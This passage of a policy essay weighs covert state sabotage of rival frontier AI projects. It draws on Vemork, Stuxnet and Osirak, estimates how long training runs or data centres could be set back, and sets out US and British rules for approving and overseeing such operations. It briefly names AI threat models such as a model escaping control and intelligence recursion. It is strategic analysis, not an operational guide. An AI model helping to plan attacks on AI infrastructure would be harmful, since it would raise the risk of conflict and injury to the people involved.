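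Officials need a plan for what to do if the operation is exposed, although the traditional lists of conditions don't include one and some officials may resist writing it because a leaked plan would reveal the operation. In 1963, before any operation began, Beijing publicly accused Washington of trying to stop its bomb. A rival that has heard years of public talk about sabotaging AI projects would also know whom to suspect.

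## Whether sabotage delays a programme

Even the best evidence of danger wouldn't justify sabotage if the rival could repair the damage in a fortnight. An operation's benefit is how much later the rival reaches its goal than it would have without the sabotage. Nobody can observe when the rival would otherwise have reached it, so historians estimate that date, and they often disagree. The best-documented attempts targeted nuclear programmes, which, like frontier AI projects, relied on large sites, scarce materials and a few specialists.

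### Norwegian heavy water

In the Second World War, German physicists wanted heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons, which helps keep a nuclear chain reaction going. Only one plant, at Vemork in occupied Norway, made it in quantity. *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995) describes four Allied attempts to cut off the supply.

When Britain decided on the first attack, in April or May 1942, its intelligence services had confirmed little more than that German nuclear research was continuing. They knew far more about Vemork, because Leif Tronstad, a chemist who had advised on building the plant, had escaped to England the previous autumn, and people inside the company that owned it passed on information. Officials could see that Germany was raising production of heavy water, but couldn't tell whether it wanted the water for a bomb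 or for something more modest.

| Date | Operation | Effect on the supply | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 1942 | British troops in gliders | None, because the gliders crashed | 41 soldiers and airmen |
| February 1943 | Raid by nine Norwegian soldiers | Production stopped for five months | None |
| November 1943 | Bombing by 173 American aircraft | Bombs hardly touched the heavy-water equipment, but Germany then ended production at Vemork | 21 Norwegians |
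| February 1944 | Three Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining stock | Most of the cargo sank | 14 Norwegians and 4 Germans |

The February 1943 raid on the Vemork heavy water plant in Norway comes closest to what advocates of sabotage have in mind, since a few men broke one vital part of the plant and hurt nobody. But Germany repaired the equipment within about two months and was producing heavy water again after five, sooner than the Allies had expected. The Allies then bombed the plant and later sank a ferry carrying heavy water and civilians, killing 35 Norwegians in the two attacks. When a delay ends, a government that has already approved one attack will feel pressure to approve another, even a deadlier one.

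Jomar Brun, an engineer who had worked at the plant, later calculated that Germany received about 2.5 tons of heavy water, half of what it might have had without the attacks. The loss made little difference to the war. Germany had given up on a bomb by the autumn of 1942, before the first attack, because its physicists expected to need three or four years. Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* suggests that the lost months may have prevented a German victory, but these dates make that unlikely. The attacks probably did hamper a smaller project to build a reactor for submarines. Physics World's *A daring raid* treats the lost heavy water as one of many problems, along with poor funding, internal disputes and Allied air raids.

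Germany's dependence on heavy water also made its programme easy to sabotage. American scientists used pure graphite for the same purpose. If the Germans had been able to switch to graphite, the loss of Vemork would have set them back much less.

In 1942 Britain was already at war with Germany, and nobody in London knew that Germany was giving up on a bomb, so the first attacks were a reasonable precaution. The later attacks, which killed civilians, are harder to defend, because from the spring of 1943 British analysts were coming to believe that Germany didn't expect to have a bomb in time. The Allies went ahead because they didn't want to take even a small risk. A government repeating an operation in peacetime would need to ask whether the original reasons for it still held.

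### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet is the best-known case of covert sabotage by computer. Most of what the public knows about how two presidents approved it comes from a 2012 New York Times article based on interviews with participants. D'Ascanio (2015), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, reproduces long extracts from it.

By 2006 President George W. Bush had few good options for slowing Iran's nuclear programme. His European allies were divided over sanctions, and the false claims about Iraq had ruined his credibility. General James Cartwright, who had set up a small cyber unit at the US Strategic Command, joined intelligence officials in proposing a new kind of weapon, software that would damage the centrifuges at Natanz. These machines spin uranium gas to concentrate the form needed for reactor fuel or bombs. American and Israeli specialists built the software, and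 the attacks began in 2008. At first they were small enough for Iranian engineers to blame bad parts or workmanship.

Bush left office without having destroyed many centrifuges. He urged his successor, Barack Obama, to keep the sabotage programme, and Obama did. In the summer of 2010 the software escaped from Natanz and spread around the world. Obama's advisers couldn't tell him how much Iran had learned. He said he didn't think they had enough information, but ordered the attacks to continue.

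*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) is the source of the familiar estimate of 1,000 lost centrifuges. It uses reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors regularly visited the plant. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 of the 8,692 centrifuges it had installed by November 2009. Natanz lost these machines within a few months, whereas at the normal failure rate, which officials close to the agency put at up to 10% a year, a plant of that size would lose up to about 870 in a full year.

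Albright and his co-authors thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation for the breakages but couldn't prove it. Faulty manufacturing was another possible cause, and they couldn't confirm that the plant used the equipment Stuxnet was designed to attack. The newspaper's sources put the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010, after the software had escaped. That date conflicts with the inspectors' figures, which are better evidence because they were recorded at the time. Participants recalling a secret programme two years later could easily have merged separate events.

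It is even less clear how long Stuxnet delayed Iran. The Russian security company Kaspersky Lab suggested that it might have set Iran back five years or more. David Sanger put the delay at "only a year or so" in The New York Times' *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes. Left Unspoken on Iran?* (2016). Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the claim of success was easy to refute. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, she found that the plant's performance improved every year, even when the attacks were supposedly crippling it.

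Albright and colleagues also found that output rose significantly in the same months that the centrifuges failed. But rising output doesn't rule out a delay. If a plant would have increased its monthly production from 100 kilograms to 150 over a year, but reached only 120 because of sabotage, its output would have grown by a fifth and it would still have fallen behind. Barzashka accepts that Natanz might have grown faster without Stuxnet. The plant also needed more uranium gas than before to make each kilogram of enriched uranium, which was a sign of strain.

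The five-year estimate is much too high. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. A literal five-year delay would mean that, without the sabotage, Iran could have had its 2013 stockpile in 2008. The public record is consistent with a delay of a few months or no delay at all. A year is possible but would be near the upper limit.

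Iran's engineers adapted by replacing broken machines quickly and becoming more careful about security. The plant was designed to allow quick replacement because breakages were so common. Barzashka adds that foreign governments relaxed because they believed Stuxnet had set the programme back, and she concludes that the attack was a net benefit to Iran if it wanted a bomb. That conclusion goes further than her evidence, because it depends on what those governments would have done without Stuxnet.

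Sanger reports that some of Obama's aides believed a covert sabotage campaign played a critical role in persuading Iran to give up much of its programme in the 2015 nuclear deal. The campaign dated back to the Clinton administration, and in it the CIA also supplied Iran with faulty equipment. The aides may be right, but sanctions had cut Iran's oil shipments by more than half in the same period, and any time gained in 2010 had probably run out before Iran accepted an interim agreement in November 2013. If sabotage helped, the delay was probably less important than Iranian leaders learning that foreign spies were deep inside their programme, which they could learn only once the operation was no longer secret.

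### Israel's sabotage and the strikes of 2025

Israel reportedly continued the campaign after the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes an attack on Natanz in April 2021, days after talks to revive the deal had begun in Vienna. News reports attributed it to Israel, but no public record shows how Benjamin Netanyahu's government reached the decision. Intelligence officials told the New York Times that Iran might need at least nine months to restore production.

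Within days of the sabotage, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, its highest level yet and much closer to the roughly 90% used in weapons. It also installed more advanced centrifuges and later moved some of its centrifuge manufacturing underground. The sabotage succeeded if measured by the number of machines broken, but Iran ended up closer to weapons-grade uranium. Iran might have raised enrichment anyway to gain leverage in the nuclear talks, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the sabotage.

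In June 2025 Israel openly bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and American bombers joined the attack nine days later. The Pentagon said the strikes had set the programme back by up to two years, but a leaked early assessment from its own intelligence agency put the delay at a few months. Inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, so no estimate based on damaged buildings could be reliable. Chellaney (2025) warned in *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* that the attack might have made an Iranian bomb inevitable, though this is a prediction about Iran's leaders rather than a finding.

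Iran still had no bomb in June 2025, which is some evidence that sabotage works, but it would be stronger evidence if Iran had been trying to build one all along. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran's supreme leader had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. The covert campaign may have delayed Iran's nuclear programme but didn't end it, and the governments behind the campaign eventually turned to bombing.

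### Osirak and the programme that followed

Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq on June 7, 1981, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government announced and defended the attack. Although it wasn't covert, it is still a useful comparison because historians have since had access to Iraqi sources and can say more about how Iraq reacted.

Begin's government feared that Iraq would use the French-built Osirak reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. The aircraft destroyed it, and France never rebuilt it. But the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), a summary by the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, says that Iraq wanted the reactor for the know-how it would need if it later acquired a more suitable one that inspectors didn't monitor. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts the raid's success partly because the reactor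 was poorly equipped to produce plutonium.

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that the raid set off a secret weapons programme that hadn't existed before. The raid gave Iraq's leaders a much stronger reason to build a bomb, though it also forced them to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The new programme was very inefficient, yet by the 1991 Gulf War Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

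*The Begin Doctrine*, from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, views the raid more favourably. It argues that the attacks on Osirak and, in 2007, on a Syrian reactor postponed both countries' programmes for much longer than the technical damage alone would have. Neither country got a bomb, but Iraq stopped because it lost a war in 1991 and had to admit inspectors, who dismantled its programme. Syria fell into civil war in 2011. These events may explain the long postponements better than the bombing does.

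The Belfer Center summary suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A state just starting out may decide that rebuilding costs too much, especially if foreign suppliers become reluctant to help. A state that has already mastered the technology can rebuild faster and has more invested in it, so an attack may make it more determined. Braut-Hegghammer calls this a plausible hypothesis, but it rests on very few cases. She counts only three limited attacks on nuclear sites outside broader bombing campaigns: Vemork, Osirak and Syria.

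If the pattern holds for AI, sabotage would delay the United States and China least. Both have many skilled engineers, large companies and leaders who regard AI as vital. A small country with one data centre and imported specialists would be easier to stop, but it would rarely pose the danger that sabotage is meant to prevent.

### The disputed pipeline explosion

Writers on cyber sabotage often also cite an earlier success. They say that in the early 1980s the CIA let the Soviet Union steal doctored control software, which then caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, repeat this story as fact in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*.

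Part of the story is well supported. A Soviet intelligence officer whom the French code-named Farewell revealed what technology Moscow was trying to steal, and the CIA arranged for the Soviets to receive faulty goods. Gus Weiss, the White House official who proposed the scheme, wrote in an account the CIA later published that flawed turbines had been installed on a gas pipeline, but he didn't mention an explosion.

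The story of the supposed 1982 pipeline explosion comes from a memoir that Thomas Reed, a former member of President Reagan's National Security Council staff, published in 2004. Nobody has produced a news report or official document from 1982 that confirms it. A retired KGB officer from the region remembered a smaller pipeline explosion that spring and blamed poor construction. He had an obvious reason to deny that the CIA had fooled his service, but there is still very little evidence for Reed's version. Even if the explosion happened, Reed's story doesn't show that it delayed anything important for long.

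### How often covert operations succeed

Nobody has a reliable success rate for sabotage. The nearest figures concern attempts to change foreign governments, which the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke studied in *Covert Regime Change*. War on the Rocks (2019) reports that her data include 64 covert American attempts between 1947 and 1989, and that most didn't stay secret. Another War on the Rocks article puts the success rate at 39%, or about 25 of the 64. It adds that most of the successes were in countries that were already American allies, such as France and Italy, where the CIA helped parties competing with communists.

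O'Rourke's figures on regime change are only a loose guide to sabotage. Changing a government requires many people to act as the sponsor hopes, while a saboteur needs only to break something. Success is also harder to judge for sabotage than for regime change. At Vemork the saboteurs destroyed exactly what they meant to, but this had little effect on Germany's nuclear research. The figures are more useful as a warning to officials who assume that an operation will work and that nobody will find out who was responsible.

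Publicly known cases are also a biased sample, and the bias can go either way. Suppose governments carry out 100 acts of sabotage and half succeed. If failed operations are easier to detect, the public might learn of 10% of the successes and 40% of the failures. It would then know of 5 successes and 20 failures, and sabotage would seem to work 20% of the time. If officials instead boast about half of their successes and hide 90% of their failures, the public would know of 25 successes and 5 failures, and sabotage would seem to work 83% of the time.

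The public record of sabotage is biased because it can miss both the most successful operations and the weakest. A perfect clandestine operation leaves the victim blaming its own engineers, so it never enters the record. A weak one may also go unnoticed because it did too little damage for anyone to investigate. Stuxnet became famous partly because it spread beyond its target and partly because participants described it to reporters. Governments' secret files would correct some of this bias, but the officials who keep them may judge their own operations generously.

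### What a saboteur could take from an AI project

With no known case of sabotage against a frontier AI project, the delays in this table are rough inferences from how developers work.

| What the rival loses | What limits the damage | Probable delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A training run that stops suddenly | Saved copies of the model | Days or weeks |
| A training run with a hidden fault | Tests, and a copy from before the fault began | Up to the length of the run, plus the search for the cause |
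| A building | Other sites and rented chips | Weeks if there is room elsewhere, perhaps a year or more if there isn't |
| Chips | New deliveries | Months, depending on supply |
| Key staff | Colleagues and written methods | Unknown |

Sabotage might stop a 65-day training run, the median for 2025 in Clancy and Naugle's sample, on day 40. If the developer saved a copy that morning, it loses the repair time and less than a day of computing. If the saboteur also destroyed every copy, the developer loses all 40 days. A fault that nobody notices until the end could waste all 65, and engineers might then spend weeks tracing it. Even so, they keep most of what they learned about building the model, so a second attempt should go more smoothly.

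Natanz withstood sabotage partly because its operators were used to replacing broken machines. Chips and connections also fail often in large AI training runs, so developers already have systems for detecting faults and restarting. A saboteur would have to cause worse failures than these systems are built to handle, which would also make the victim more likely to suspect an attack.

A destroyed data centre would take much longer to replace than a training run, but the developer only needs enough chips somewhere else to continue, even if it has to take them from paying customers. The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours reports that four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with 15 hard drives in each of their suitcases. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to train a model and fly home with it. A project that can move its data this way doesn't depend on one building, though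 a frontier run needs far more hardware than those 300 servers.

The time needed to prepare would be another difficulty. The plan behind Stuxnet dates from 2006, and the attacks began in 2008. Natanz changed fairly slowly in that time, but the size of the largest AI data centre has been doubling about every seven months. A developer might have moved its most important work to another site, with different equipment, before a saboteur was ready.

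**Chips.** The delay from losing chips depends on how fast new ones arrive. If a developer's stock also doubles every seven months, its deliveries over the next seven months will equal everything it owns today. If those deliveries continued as planned, the developer would need about one month to get back to its old total after losing a tenth of its chips, about four months after losing half, and seven after losing them all. If its stock doubled only every 14 months, each delay would be twice as long.

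Chinese developers would find lost chips harder to replace. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. China can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it struggles to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Only about 16% of the AI chips that Huawei produced in 2026 used Chinese memory.

Many of the chips that Chinese companies use are outside China. Tencent has a deal to rent chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway. Most of the rented computing power is in Malaysia and Singapore. An American operation against one of these sites would damage the economy of an ally or partner, and perhaps an American company's property. The Chinese company could then look for chips to rent elsewhere.

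Hiring away, arresting or killing key staff could slow a project without damaging any equipment. Iranian nuclear scientists have been killed in such a campaign, and Hillary Clinton publicly condemned the killings as US secretary of state. Murdering a private company's employees in peacetime would be indefensible however much it delayed the project. No published evidence shows how long losing a few leading engineers would delay an AI company. Few people know how to manage the largest training runs, but their colleagues work from the same code and records. China also has a large pool of replacements, since more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees there.

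Most Chinese developers also publish their best models for anyone to download. Once that happens, sabotage can't undo the release, and other companies can develop the model further.

### The size of the American lead

The value of a delay also depends on how close the competitors are. According to 80,000 Hours, the best Chinese models in late 2026 scored about as well across dozens of tests as American models had six and a half months earlier. Tests can compare only models that outsiders can use, so the gap between unreleased models may differ.

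If the United States made a leading Chinese company lose a complete 65-day training run, the American lead over that company would grow from six and a half months to under nine. The lead over China as a whole would grow less, because Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Zhipu all develop their own models. The extra two months might matter if the threat depended on a single Chinese project, but would matter much less if another Chinese company was only weeks behind.

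China would face a larger task, because to catch up it would have to delay every leading American company by more than six months while its own work continued. Even that might not be enough. Chinese companies ask strong American models millions of questions and train their own models to imitate the answers, a method called distillation. If sabotage stopped American models from improving, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and China's own progress would slow.

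The United States could also try to stop distillation instead of resorting to sabotage. Researchers estimate that, on computing power alone, China should be about 13 months behind. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that distillation closes roughly half of that gap. If American companies could stop it, the lead might grow by about six months, more than sabotaging a single training run could achieve. They probably couldn't stop all of it. But Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, and copying on that scale should be easier to obstruct than a hidden laboratory.

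Restricting hardware can also gain time. When the United States threatened to restrict shipments of AI chips to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". He also pushed for looser limits on chip sales abroad, and in January 2026 the US government approved exports to China of one of Nvidia's top chips, although the Chinese government told its companies to hold off buying it. A government that can gain months by selling fewer chips can hardly justify risking a war to gain the same time through sabotage.

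An attack might speed up the project it was meant to slow. Suppose a Chinese project has 18 months of work left and sabotage destroys six months' progress, leaving 24. If Beijing responds with enough money and staff to work 50% faster, the project finishes in 16 months, two months earlier than without the attack. A one-third increase in pace would cancel the delay. Iraq's reaction to the bombing of its Osirak reactor suggests this is a serious possibility. After an attack, a company building a commercial model could become part of a secret state programme with better protection and fewer outside observers.

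### When weeks or months would matter

A short delay could still be valuable if another safeguard was nearly in place. If inspectors would reach a site in two weeks, stopping a training run for three weeks might keep a dangerous model from being finished before they arrived. A delay could also help if an agreement was about to take effect, or if engineers had nearly fixed a flaw that could let the model escape control, though three weeks would do little good if the fix needed two years.

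Each week of delay would matter more during an intelligence recursion. If a recursion achieved six months of ordinary progress every month, stopping it for a month would hold back six months' worth, which might give other governments a last chance to negotiate. But the developer would make up the lost progress within a month of restarting, so the pause would only postpone the danger unless those governments used it to prevent the restart.

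The leader's distance from the next competitor also matters. If a second company was three weeks behind, delaying the leader by a month would put the second company in front. That could be an improvement if the second company was much safer. If both were equally reckless, the saboteur would have taken a risk only to change which company won. If the leader was three months ahead, a two-month delay would leave it in front even if the operation worked as planned.

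Governments would find it hardest to use a short delay for diplomacy if they had not already prepared for talks. Iran and six world powers took about 20 months to move from their interim agreement in November 2013 to the final deal in July 2015, and negotiators had met in secret before the interim agreement. The loss of a 65-day training run would cause a delay about a tenth as long. A government that wanted sabotage to create time for talks would need to have its terms, and a way to deliver them, ready before it approved the operation.

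## Who approves covert sabotage, and who should

Whoever approves an act of sabotage has to judge whether a delay of weeks or months is worth the risk of a wider conflict. In the United States, that person may be the president or the defense secretary, depending on which agency carries out the operation. In Britain and Canada, ministers decide. None of the three countries' legislatures can veto an operation in advance.

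### What American law asks of a president

The main rules on covert action are in section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. They would cover secretly stopping a foreign company's training run unless one of the exceptions applied.

Before a covert action begins, the president must determine that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. The written version of this decision is called a finding, and no agency may spend money on the action without one. A finding must meet several conditions:

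- It names every agency that will pay for the action or play a significant part in it.
- It states whether outsiders, such as a foreign intelligence service, will take part.
- It authorises nothing that would break the Constitution or an American statute.
- It comes before the action, because a president can't use one to approve something that has already happened. In an emergency the president may decide first, but officials must record the decision at the time and put it into a written finding within 48 hours.

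None of these conditions concerns the quality of the evidence. A president could sign a finding against a Chinese AI project without seeing any estimate of how dangerous it was or how long sabotage would delay it. The statute is stricter about exposure. Since 2014 it has required a written plan for each type of activity in a covert action, covering how to respond if the public learns of it.

The president normally has to report a finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may limit the report to eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each committee. The other committee members learn that a finding exists and get a general description. Within 180 days the president must show them the finding or explain to the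 eight leaders why it has to stay restricted. Since a typical frontier training run lasts about 65 days, most committee members might see the details only after the run was over.

The president can also begin without telling anyone in Congress, but must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The statute doesn't define "timely".

Even legislators who are told in advance can't forbid the operation. Under Section 3091 of the U.S. Code, a president doesn't need the intelligence committees' approval to start. Members can object in private, and Congress can refuse to fund it. In December 1975 the Senate voted to cut off money for a CIA operation in Angola, and the ban became law about seven weeks later. With the same delay, a 65-day training run that began on the day of the Senate vote would be four-fifths finished when the ban became law, and the public vote would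 have alerted its owners to the planned sabotage.

### The military exception

Section 3093 excludes "traditional military activities" but doesn't define the phrase. In 2018, Congress settled much of the argument over whether computer attacks qualify. Under section 394 of Title 10, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, a clandestine military operation in cyberspace counts as a traditional military activity and so needs no finding.

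The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* acknowledges that covert and clandestine activity can be hard to tell apart. Section 394 makes this harder by defining a clandestine operation as one the government intends not to be "apparent or acknowledged publicly", which is almost exactly how section 3093 describes covert action. The same attack on a data centre could therefore be a covert action if the CIA carried it out and a traditional military activity if US Cyber Command did.

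Under Section 394, the armed forces must be defending the United States or its allies, and the president or the defense secretary must have authorised the operation. But an administration that regarded a rival's superintelligence as a threat to national survival could easily call sabotage defensive.

Congress granted a narrower power in the same 2018 law. Friedman's *The U.S. Playbook for Digital Warfare* describes it as permission for proportionate action abroad against ongoing cyber campaigns by Russia, China, Iran or North Korea. Training an AI model is not a cyber campaign. Sabotaging a private company's training run would also be a strange response to Volt Typhoon's years inside American networks, since the company had no part in those intrusions, though a government might cite them as justification.

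These provisions apply only to operations in cyberspace. The committees that drafted the exception for traditional military activities in 1991 had in mind operations linked to fighting that was under way or expected. A peacetime break-in by commandos at a Chinese data centre would fit that description badly, so the president would probably need a finding to order it.

### One operation, two routes

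Suppose American analysts believe that a Chinese company is 40 days into a 65-day training run, and that the finished model could begin an intelligence recursion. Officials can disable the site's cooling through its computer network, and expect this to stop the run for a month.

If the CIA carries out covert sabotage, the president has to sign a finding. A 1981 executive order assigns covert action to the CIA unless the president decides another agency would do better. If the president signs the finding on Monday and informs the intelligence committees on Tuesday, the operation can begin on Wednesday.

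If Cyber Command carries out the sabotage, the defense secretary may be able to approve it under powers the president has delegated. Congress may not hear of it until after the attack, because Section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires written notice of a "sensitive" military cyber operation within 48 hours afterwards. The notice goes to the committees that oversee and fund the armed forces, rather than to the intelligence committees.

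| | CIA covert action | Military cyber operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who signs | The president | The president or the defense secretary |
| Who in Congress must know beforehand | The intelligence committees or eight leaders, unless the president withholds prior notice | Nobody |
| Who learns afterwards | The intelligence committees, including about significant failures | The defence committees, within 48 hours if the operation is sensitive, and at quarterly briefings |
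| Who can call it off | The president | The president or the defense secretary |
| What Congress can do | Object, or cut off the money | Object, or cut off the money, probably after the attack |

An operation against a country the United States isn't fighting is sensitive if the Pentagon sees at least a medium chance of political retaliation or unwanted detection. It is also sensitive if the Pentagon expects at least medium collateral effects, or at least a medium gain or loss of intelligence. Sabotage of a leading Chinese AI project should meet several of these tests. But the Pentagon makes the estimates itself, and if it rated every risk low, the operation might not come up until the next quarterly briefing. Another rule partly closes this gap by requiring notice within 48 hours when the armed forces use an approved cyber capability as a weapon.

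The months of preparation get less attention. Section 394 counts "preparation of the environment" as a military cyber activity. Ali (2019) argues in *The Bloody Nose* that section 395 won't change the oversight of some of this work, particularly operations that prepare for a conventional attack. Oversight of an operation against an AI target could have the same weakness. Legislators might get prompt written notice when the cooling failed, but only a line in a quarterly briefing about American operators first entering the network, even though the Chinese could discover the operators at any time after that.

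A court is unlikely to intervene under either route. The Chinese company might not know whom to sue, and American judges usually avoid disputes over secret operations abroad. In practice, the president's own advisers and lawyers are best placed to stop the operation.

An administration free to choose would have good reason to prefer the military route, because it requires neither the finding nor the advance notice. But that is a poor basis for choosing, because the Chinese government would have the same reasons to retaliate whichever agency did the damage.

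### How presidents came to delegate cyberattacks

Congress first required presidential findings in December 1974, through the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, to stop presidents from denying responsibility for covert operations. The next year a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated CIA plots to kill foreign leaders and often couldn't establish whether a president had approved them. Subordinates had spoken to presidents in hints, partly so that the presidents could later deny knowing about the plots.

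The Senate and House then created permanent intelligence committees, but observers described early notices of covert action as oral and often cursory, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019), and only the committees' senior members and one or two staff received them.

The Iran-Contra affair showed how easily an administration could evade the rules. In late 1985 President Ronald Reagan signed a finding to approve an arms shipment to Iran that the CIA had already helped deliver. On January 17, 1986, he signed another authorising secret missile transfers, and he ordered the CIA not to tell Congress. A few months later, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), CIA director William Casey signed an agreement to warn the Senate committee before an operation supplied significant military equipment for the first time. The committee didn't learn about the missiles until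 the press reported the deal that November.

In 1991 Congress responded by requiring written findings and forbidding retroactive ones. The law still let presidents delay notifying Congress in some cases, so a future president could repeat part of what Reagan did and argue that it was lawful.

In 2012 President Barack Obama signed PPD-20, a secret directive that set out when computer attacks needed the president's approval. It became public the next year. An article republished by Common Dreams (2013) quotes its central rule, that operations "reasonably likely to result in significant consequences require specific presidential approval". The text at the National Security Archive defines those consequences as loss of life, significant retaliation against the United States, significant property damage, serious harm to foreign policy or serious economic harm. Sabotage of a frontier AI project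 would risk at least two of these, so it would have needed the president's approval under PPD-20. Agency heads could act without that approval only in an emergency, against an imminent threat or an ongoing attack.

President Donald Trump rescinded the directive in 2018. CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations* describes the directive's process as intricate, with legal and policy reviews by several agencies. The directive's replacement, NSPM-13, let the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations, according to a 2020 speech by the Pentagon's top lawyer quoted in CyberScoop's *State to gain authorities to monitor DOD cyber ops*. NSPM-13's full text is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether those authorities could cover sabotage of a Chinese training run.

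The Biden administration reviewed the policy but apparently kept most of the delegation. According to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*, the State Department wanted more say, partly to warn countries whose networks American forces would pass through. It gained a limited role, but the White House mostly sided with the Pentagon. Lin (2022), in *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*, criticized framing the issue as a struggle between the White House and the Pentagon. For sabotage of an AI project, the old test of significant consequences is more useful than either side's claim to control, because it separates routine operations from those that could start a conflict.

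The CIA reportedly gained similar freedom in 2018. Axios' *The CIA's new license to cyberattack* (2020), by the lead reporter on the original Yahoo News story, describes a finding that let the agency approve many covert cyber operations without going to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security decisions. Former officials said approval, which had once taken months or years, could now take weeks. The finding named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and allowed operations that damage infrastructure. It also lowered the standard of proof needed to attack companies and charities suspected of secretly working for hostile intelligence services.

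The account depends on unnamed former officials, and no public document shows whether the finding is still in force. If it is, some officials might try to use it against a Chinese AI company they believed was helping Chinese intelligence.

Hot Air's *Secret Trump order gives CIA more powers to launch cyberattacks* (2020) notes that earlier findings usually had a particular aim, such as preventing an Iranian bomb, whereas this one authorised a capability. Such a broad finding is hard to reconcile with the statute's requirement of "identifiable foreign policy objectives". Even so, section 3093 requires separate notice to Congress of any "significant undertaking" under an existing finding. In judging significance, the president must consider, among other factors, whether exposure would seriously damage diplomatic relations, as exposure of an attack on China's leading AI project plainly could.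 If officials followed the law, the president would therefore have to be told of the operation even if the CIA had the power to approve it.

### Private companies and the August 2026 memorandum

On August 12, 2026, Trump extended offensive cyber work to private companies. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) orders a programme in which vetted American firms, under government control, can spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups. It excludes any group that is an institutional part of a foreign government or is wholly directed by one, so it does not authorise sabotage of a state's AI project.

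Two directors run the programme, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. Every proposed operation needs their review and written approval. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. Cooper and Chertoff (2026) point out in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that the memorandum leaves open whether anyone else may approve such operations.

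The programme excludes governments as targets, but officials are to presume that a foreign group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Cooper and Chertoff think this presumption may be aimed at hackers who act as proxies for states. But most frontier AI developers are also private, and an official who called the distillation of American models "cyber-enabled crime" might try to put a Chinese AI company on the target list. The operating procedures should rule this out, because it is far outside the programme's stated purpose of fighting fraud and extortion.

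Those procedures were due by October 11. Four days later, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still laying the groundwork and hadn't settled how to pay or protect the firms. Government agencies are exempt from the main American anti-hacking law, but Cooper and Chertoff note that no court has squarely decided whether the exemption covers contractors. They warn that a company using AI agents could be liable if an agent went beyond the approved operation.

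Even if those problems were solved, private firms would be the wrong choice to sabotage an AI project. The firms with the most relevant knowledge may compete with the target or sell services to its competitors, and using them would give Beijing a reason to treat American technology companies as combatants.

### Britain and Canada

British law sets stricter requirements for a spy to copy a file abroad than to damage a machine there. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence officer in Britain who hacks a foreign network to obtain information generally needs a warrant issued by a minister and approved by a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge. This is known as the double lock.

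Sabotage abroad would normally come under section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which lets a minister, usually the foreign secretary, authorise acts overseas that would otherwise be unlawful in Britain. The minister must be satisfied that the acts are necessary for the agency's work and that their likely consequences are reasonable. No judge has to agree first, although the Investigatory Powers Commissioner reviews these authorisations later. Since sabotage usually starts with spying, a judge might approve the intrusion into a Chinese data centre's network without having any say over the sabotage that followed.

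British ministers can also approve acts in advance, because an authorisation lasts six months and can cover a whole class of acts. Parliament learns less than Congress does, because its Intelligence and Security Committee can usually examine an operation only after it ends, and only if the prime minister agrees that it is of significant national interest.

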